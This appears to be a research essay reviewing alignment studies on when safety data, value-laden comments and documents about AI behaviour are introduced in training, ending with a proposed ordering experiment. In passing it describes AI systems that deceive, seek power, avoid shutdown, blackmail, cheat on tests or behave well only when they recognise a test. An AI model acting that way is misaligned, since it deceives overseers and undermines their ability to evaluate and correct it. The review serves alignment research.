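A developer who wants a model to learn a concept before its first reward can teach the concept at the beginning of pretraining, near the end, or throughout. Model spec midtraining adds its documents near the end. Other researchers have varied how much material about a subject a model trains on during pretraining, or moved the same material from one stage to another, and then checked which effects lasted through later training.

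### A sharper concept of toxicity

Developers usually filter abusive text out of pretraining data so that the model won't learn to write it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that filtering also leaves the model with a less distinct concept of toxicity, which makes toxic behaviour harder to train away.

They gave "blurred" an exact meaning. Suppose each feature that a network represents corresponds to a direction in its internal activity, written as a vector v of length 1. A feature is entangled to the extent that its direction overlaps with that of some other feature:

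entanglement of feature i = largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other feature j

In a network with more features than dimensions, some features' directions have to overlap. If toxicity shares a direction with informality, for example, pushing a model away from toxicity will also make it more formal. An entanglement value of 0 means that a feature's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it coincides with one of them. In a tiny network with four dimensions and twelve features, the features with little training data were the most entangled, and their entanglement fell as the researchers added more examples of them.

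For the main experiment, the researchers trained language models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text. They added different amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, ranging from 0% to 25% of the total. They trained each model twice with different random seeds. In the model with the most forum text, probes for toxic text were only about 1 percentage point more accurate on average, but more parts of the network had very accurate probes.

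Li and colleagues then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Another was steering, which changes no weights but shifts the network's activity away from the toxic direction while it writes. On a scale from 0 to 100, the toxicity of the models' writing was:

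| Treatment | Clean text only | 10% forum text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with forum text started out more toxic than the model trained on clean text, but ended up less toxic under every treatment. DPO lowered the forum model's toxicity score by 22 points, compared with 2.5 for the clean model. Strong steering made the forum model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Medium steering did about as much damage to it as strong steering did to the clean model, but still brought its toxicity down to 8.2. With more than 10% forum text, steering began to work less well again.

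This is the most direct test so far of whether a better concept makes a value easier to train, and the result is encouraging. However, probes worked nearly as well on the clean model, so it also had a concept of toxicity, and the experiment compares a sharper concept with a blurrier one. It supports the idea that reward works better on a clear concept, but not the stricter claim that reward can do nothing without one. The largest gains also came from steering, which is closer to Byrnes's plan to adjust a concept's worth directly than to reward. The researchers varied the amount of forum text, not when it appeared in training.

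### Starting safety data early or late

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when the interventions began. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, beginning with text that a classifier had rated safe. After 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, they added harmful web pages that another model had rewritten to explain the dangers, along with examples of an assistant refusing harmful requests. They trained a fourth model only on safe text for all 600 billion tokens. In one version, they also scattered a special tag through harmful passages, so that the models learned to predict the tag when a text turned harmful.

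Under ordinary decoding, in which a model samples each token from the ten most likely, the models that started at 20% or 60% were usually the safest, both straight after pretraining and after instruction training. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe after pretraining. The researchers then trained the models on school mathematics problems, because even harmless training of this kind can weaken a model's refusals. The model that started at 20% withstood this training best.

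The ranking was different inside the networks, where probes separated safe from harmful text most cleanly in the model that started at 0%, especially if it had also learned the tag. That model was also usually the safest under another decoding method, which keeps ten possible continuations and repeatedly discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag.

The results may differ because these tests use different standards for having a concept. A probe and the tag-based method both read the information from outside the network, and in the tag-based method a separate program throws away continuations. Under ordinary decoding, the model has to use the concept in its own choices. Starting early may therefore have produced a clearer concept of harm that had less influence on what the model wrote, like the robot that could tell diamonds from glass in videos but still went to both.

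Sam and colleagues suggest that very early safety data might interfere with learning the basics of language and leave the model with shallow rules, while the tag would benefit from practice throughout pretraining. They didn't test either idea, and one of their results doesn't fit well. When they searched for strings of characters that would trick each model into answering harmful requests, tag-based decoding resisted best in the models that started at 20% and 60%. Under ordinary decoding, the starting point made no noticeable difference to how well the models resisted these attacks.

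The models that started on safety data earlier also got more of it. The model that started at 0% trained on the mixture with safety data for all 600 billion tokens, while the others had it for 480 billion, 240 billion and none. Sam and colleagues argue that timing must matter beyond quantity, because more safety data didn't consistently make the models safer. But an intermediate amount could work best even if timing had no effect. Li and colleagues found such a pattern with forum text, which, when combined with steering, worked best at about 10% of the training data.

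### Moving the same lessons

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, separated the effect of timing from the effect of amount much better. They had an AI model write short comments on about a tenth of the documents in a 500-billion-token collection. Each comment came after a marker that stood for the assistant and gave a first-person moral response to the document, based on a written constitution.

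The researchers trained one model with 3 billion parameters on documents with these comments throughout pretraining. They trained another on the same documents without comments, then repeated the documents with comments in the final stage of pretraining, training the model to predict only the comments. Both models therefore learned to predict the same tokens, but at different times. The researchers then fine-tuned both on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant expressed the values in the constitution.

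The early model followed the constitution better. It also chose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas that its training hadn't covered, while adding the comments late brought no improvement. The early model's advantage over the late model on risky choices was about 4 percentage points in smaller models trained on 100 billion tokens, and 19 points in the larger ones. The researchers also used the choices to infer a ranking of values for each model. Truthfulness and justice ranked highest for the early model, while learning and creativity ranked highest for the late model and for models trained without the comments.

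Late comments worked at least as well as early ones at making the model resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass its refusals. So the best time for a lesson may depend on whether developers want to change what a model refuses or how it weighs one value against another.

Pretraining usually ends with a falling learning rate, so a late comment changes the weights less than the same comment would earlier. This could explain part of the result, but it can't easily explain why the late comments were enough for jailbreaks. The benefits also shrank when the later conversations used ordinary answers that didn't match the character in the comments, so early training alone did not secure the values.

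The experiment is good evidence that values taught early can outlast supervised fine-tuning. But these comments taught moral concepts and a moral point of view at the same time, so the experiment doesn't test whether a neutral concept has to come before a reward.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and midtrained them on another 50 billion. They added AI-written stories, news articles and research papers about AI systems in high-stakes situations, at a rate of about 1%. In some of these documents the AI system behaves well, and in others it deceives people, seeks power or avoids being shut down.

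The models were tested on thousands of questions that each offered one good and one bad action. Without added documents, the model chose the bad action 45% of the time. Adding documents about well-behaved AI to the training text reduced this to 9%. On questions whose scenarios had no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text helped less, leaving the rates at 31% and 22%, respectively.

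Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents only in midtraining, or only in a short final stage of 1 billion tokens, half of which came from the documents. All the models then went through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The table shows how often they chose the bad action on the questions with matching documents. The wording of the prompts differed slightly before and after post-training.

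| Documents added | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Good behaviour, throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Good behaviour, midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Good behaviour, final stage only | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Bad behaviour, throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Bad behaviour, midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Bad behaviour, final stage only | 73.5% | 45.7% |

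The later the models were trained on documents about good behaviour, the better they did before post-training. Post-training then removed 4 points of the benefit when the documents had been included throughout, compared with 18 for midtraining and 14 for the final stage. At first sight, the benefit lasts better when training on the documents starts early.

But the model that read the documents throughout training read about 5.5 billion tokens of them, while the other two read 500 million each, which might explain its smaller loss. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were nearly the same, at 9.3% for documents throughout and 9.4% for the final stage. A developer could reasonably choose the final stage, which needs about a tenth of the data and no new pretraining. The midtraining and final-stage models read the same amount, and the final-stage model did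 better after post-training, perhaps because its documents were more concentrated. Each arrangement was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The strangest result came from the model that read about bad behaviour throughout. After post-training, it behaved better than the model without added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that it had learned to recognise bad behaviour, which made the behaviour easier to train away, much as Li and colleagues found with toxicity. This would be an example of a concept making later training more effective. But the explanation would also have to account for why the same kind of documents made the final model worse when they came late. Some of the improvement also came before post-training. The model's rate of bad choices dropped in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, while it was still reading about bad behaviour, and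 the researchers have no clear explanation for this.

### After reinforcement on reasoning tasks

Tice and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which is now a large part of how developers train commercial models. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) adds it, using three versions of a model similar to the company's reasoning model o4-mini. One version trained on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about good behaviour, another on the same amount about bad behaviour, and the third on neither. All three then learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in mathematics, programming and other subjects. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the documents' effect.

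The three models ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, but the gaps between them were smaller than in the original study. They were even smaller on questions less closely related to the documents.

In realistic conversations, the model trained on documents about good behaviour and the model trained on documents about bad behaviour scored about equally well on most tests, and at least as well as the model trained on neither. The exceptions were a test of blackmail, where the documents about good behaviour worked better, and a test of concern for people's long-term well-being, where those about bad behaviour did. All three models had about the same average scores when they acted as agents, for example on programming problems that they could pass only by cheating. Scores on most of the conversation tests also rose during reinforcement learning, which affected the results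 more than the documents did.

OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made AI misbehaviour more salient, so the models learned good behaviour from fewer rewards. Under Williams's rule, a more active concept would get more credit. This would explain why good and bad examples often both helped, since both sets are about the same choices.

However, these rewards were for correct answers, not for good behaviour. A salient concept of deception can get credit only if it affects what earns the reward, which seems unlikely in most mathematics problems. Honest reasoning might lead to correct answers more often, but nobody has shown that this happened here. OpenAI also says the documents may have made the models better at recognising tests. The models might then behave well in tests without their values having changed.

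A fourth version could be trained on 340 million tokens of neutral text that explains deception, oversight and shutdown but doesn't describe any AI system's choices. If it did as well as the other two, the subject matter would be enough, as the salience explanation predicts. A fifth could be trained on the same amount of unrelated text, because the model trained on neither set also had less training in total.

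OpenAI's result makes it doubtful that documents like these have lasting effects on their own, but OpenAI tested only one kind of document, inserted at one point in training. Minder and colleagues had much better results when they included lessons from the start, though no reinforcement learning followed.

### Following values through post-training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved copies of four base models during training to check when the models' expressed values changed. At each stage, they asked the models 550 questions about subjects such as immigration and abortion, and had another model judge whether each answer supported a position, opposed it or stayed neutral.

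The answers changed most during supervised fine-tuning, often very early. When a small Llama model was trained on real conversations with a chatbot, its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all in the first 9% of training. When the same model was trained on a dataset of simple tasks instead, it became more supportive of immigration. Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so they may be setting the models' values without meaning to.

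Preference training then changed these stances very little, and Bhatia and colleagues found a simpler reason for this than persistence. The preferred and rejected answers in two popular datasets usually took the same stance and differed more in style, so the training rarely rewarded a change of stance.

To provide a reason, they made 9,453 prompts with one answer on each side of an issue. DPO now shifted the models' stances a good deal, especially towards positions they already favoured. PPO, a common method of reinforcement learning, still left them almost unchanged. PPO as used here has a built-in brake, since it maximises

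expected reward − β × distance from the model before this stage

where β is a positive number that the engineers choose. Lowering β let the stances move further. Early values can therefore last because engineers penalise later change, much as biology protects a chick's first attachment.

In an informal 2026 update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team likewise found that most of Gemini's safety-related properties seem to come from pretraining together with supervised fine-tuning, not from later reinforcement learning. The team was surprised by this and warns that it may not hold for other models or future versions of Gemini.

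In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) swapped the order of two training methods. They trained models on survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly answered differently. After supervised fine-tuning, some models had DPO and then GRPO, and others had the reverse. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and rewards each one relative to the average for those answers.

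When one side's answers were more common in the training data, models usually came to favour that side more strongly than the data did. This exaggeration was weakest when GRPO came last, after DPO, and much stronger when DPO came last. Liu and colleagues think DPO makes a model so confident that GRPO has few differing answers to compare. If a model gives one answer 99% of the time, eight samples will all agree in about 92% of cases, and the relative reward is then zero. If it gives that answer 60% of the time, all eight agree in less than 2% of cases.

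However, every stage except the last used balanced data, so swapping the methods also changed which method trained on the one-sided data. Models trained with only GRPO after fine-tuning showed a similarly weak effect, so the last method probably explains much of the difference.

Their tests of how well a preference resists removal are more informative about persistence. They started with 11 copies of Llama whose preferences ranged from fully Republican to almost fully Democratic. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced data brought every copy close to neutral. With DPO, balanced data left each copy near its starting point, and only a clear majority of opposing answers could bring the most extreme copies back toward neutral. When GRPO was part of the training, some copies never became neutral, whatever mixture of data they used.

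Early preferences also left traces in models that no longer showed them. Liu and colleagues compared copies that had favoured Democratic answers from the first stage with copies that had switched to them from Republican answers. Both showed the same preference before the researchers fine-tuned them on Republican answers. After three stages of training, the copies that had switched lost 83% of their Democratic answers, while the others lost 28%. After two stages, the figures were 37% and 26%.

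More training on the early lesson doesn't necessarily protect it. In the dispatch task, Baines and colleagues varied the midtraining from 1 million to 1 billion tokens and found that the mix of fine-tuning examples affected behaviour much more than even large changes in the amount of midtraining. Changing 2% of the examples to favour the charter cut the profit-trained model's choice of the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%. The corresponding change in the charter-trained model made it more sensitive to price, so it followed the charter less often as the right crew became more expensive.

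### An experiment on order alone

No study has yet given models the same lessons in the same amounts, varied only whether the concept or the reward comes first, and then applied heavy reinforcement learning. Minder and colleagues come closest to the first part, and OpenAI comes closest to the last.

Researchers could adapt the earlier robot test to language models by inventing a concept, such as a ship's pilot's duty to always warn another vessel of the danger it is *least able to see*. The obvious proxy for this duty is to warn of the *nearest* danger. The documents that introduce the concept should explain the duty without praising it. Otherwise, they would also teach the value, as the documents in most of these studies do.

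The rewarded lessons would ask a model to choose a warning, using only cases in which the nearest danger is also the hardest to see. Four groups of models would get the same documents and the same rewards:

| Group | Order |
|---|---|
| Early concept | Documents at the start of pretraining, rewards after pretraining |
| Late concept | Documents at the end of pretraining, rewards after pretraining |
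| Reward first | Rewards after pretraining, then the documents |
| Mixed | Documents and rewards together after pretraining |

Ordinary text would fill the gaps, so that every model trained on the same text in total. The learning rate would have to be the same wherever the documents appeared.

As in the robot test, every group would then get the same final training. Here it would be reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and agent tasks, continued until scores stopped rising. In one version, these tasks would have nothing to do with ships. In another, 2% of them would reward a warning about the nearest danger when a different danger was harder to see. During this training, the researchers would test each model on unrewarded cases where the two rules conflict, and check separately that it still had the concept.

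If teaching the concept first influences which value a learner forms, the two groups that read the documents before their rewards should follow the duty more often than the group that was rewarded first. If that advantage lasts, it should remain after the unrelated reinforcement. If it disappears, later training can remove the effect of the order even without contradicting the lesson. Comparing the early and late groups would show whether the stage of pretraining also matters.

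A small version of the experiment would be cheap. Li and colleagues trained each of their 1-billion-parameter models in under 200 GPU hours. At the $1.75 an hour that Tice and colleagues assume, 20 runs, five for each order, would cost about $7,000 before the reinforcement learning. But a small model might show no effect even if larger ones would. Baines and colleagues found that no amount of midtraining they tried affected the choices of a 4-billion-parameter model, and in Minder and colleagues' work the advantage of early lessons grew with scale. Tice and colleagues' models cost about $35,000 each, so 20 runs at that size would cost about $700,000.
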